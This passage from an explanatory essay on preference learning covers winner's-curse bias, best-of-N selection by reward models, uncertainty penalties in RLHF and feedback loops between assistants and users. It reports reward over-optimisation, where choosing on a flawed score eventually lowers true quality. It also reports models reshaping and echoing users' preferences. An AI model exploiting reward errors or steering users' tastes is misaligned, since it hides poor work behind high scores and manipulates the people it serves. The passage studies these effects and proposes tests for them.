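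Companies that test product changes face the same bias. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) says that priors estimated from past experiments have helped in specific settings, but that after selection, Bayesian estimates are arguably especially sensitive to the prior.

### Choosing answers with a reward model

When a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, a larger N makes the choice depend more on the reward model's most extreme scores. With 64 answers, half of the winners come from roughly the top 1 per cent of the score distribution. A reward model that is accurate on typical answers can still be wrong in that range. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a constructed example in which selection by a flawed score first raises the true reward from 0.31 to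 0.68 and then lowers it toward 0.10.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of choosing from more answers depends on how often very large scoring errors occur. If the errors follow a bell curve and do not depend on the answer's quality, choosing from more answers never makes the expected result worse. If very large errors are much more common than in a bell curve, an extreme score eventually carries almost no information about quality, and the result falls back to that of a random choice. The result can be worse than random if the scores of bad answers are the noisiest.

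Their tests on real reward models are fairly reassuring. The tests combined 13 reward models with five tasks and used up to 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth of scores were at least as accurate as the average answer. The six failures all involved writing code, and in four of them choosing from more answers cut accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points. A program or answer key could check every answer, so these tests provide less evidence about preferences, which can't be checked that way.

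A common defence is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of the penalty for a reward with a normal posterior:

cautious reward = mean − variance/(2β),

where β is the same penalty on drift from the reference model as in preference tuning. For the user at the start of this section and β = 0.4, the cautious reward is 0.375 under the plug-in posterior and −0.045 under the corrected one. The plug-in system would still favour the short answer, so the penalty fails to prevent the mistake it is meant to prevent.

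The minus sign comes from assuming that an adversary makes the rewards worse than the posterior implies. Treating the uncertain reward as evidence in Bayes' rule instead gives a plus sign, so uncertain answers get a bonus. Hahami and colleagues also note that ordinary reward models do not provide a variance, and that a variance estimated from five separately trained models has a relative error of about 71 per cent. They derive the rule but do not test it on a trained model.

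### When actions shape the next data

An assistant that gives short answers without asking may never observe another choice between short and long ones. Under the corrected posterior, this user has a 13.7 per cent chance of preferring long answers, and the assistant would not find out. If the fitted spread is zero, no question has any value, however often the assistant could use the answer, so it never asks anyone. The next fit then uses data that contain little evidence against the prior. This argument follows from the value-of-asking formula, but no experiment appears to have measured the effect in a system with a fitted preference prior.

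The system may also change what people want. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes recommender systems that reinforce the tastes they respond to, and data labellers who let AI models influence their judgments or do the work for them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that language models both learn from and influence human preferences, and can end up repeating people's opinions back to them. It also argues that personalisation keeps this loop and only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

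A simple calculation shows how such a loop could go unnoticed. Suppose users' preferences start with a variance of 1, and each round the system gets one new score per user with a sampling variance of 1. It estimates each user's preference with a correctly fitted prior and answers accordingly, and each user's taste then moves halfway toward the estimate. The variance of true preferences falls to 0.63 after one round, 0.34 after two, and 0.15 after three. Because the prior is correct in every round, the system would keep passing calibration tests while its users became more alike.

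The halfway shift is an assumption, and people may adapt far less or react against what they get. Feedback also need not make everyone alike. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes how feedback can push models in different directions. The theory of deference doesn't settle how people's preferences will change, because cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person's reward function stays fixed throughout each episode, as a commenter on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* points out.

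Developers could test for both kinds of feedback. They could question a small random sample of users, regardless of what the posterior implies about the value of asking. This would reveal preferences that the system has stopped looking for, but not whether the system had changed users' preferences, since the sampled users' preferences would have changed too. To detect that change, developers would need a comparison group whose answers do not depend on the system's estimates. In the example above, the variance in that group would stay at 1 while it fell to 0.15 among everyone else.
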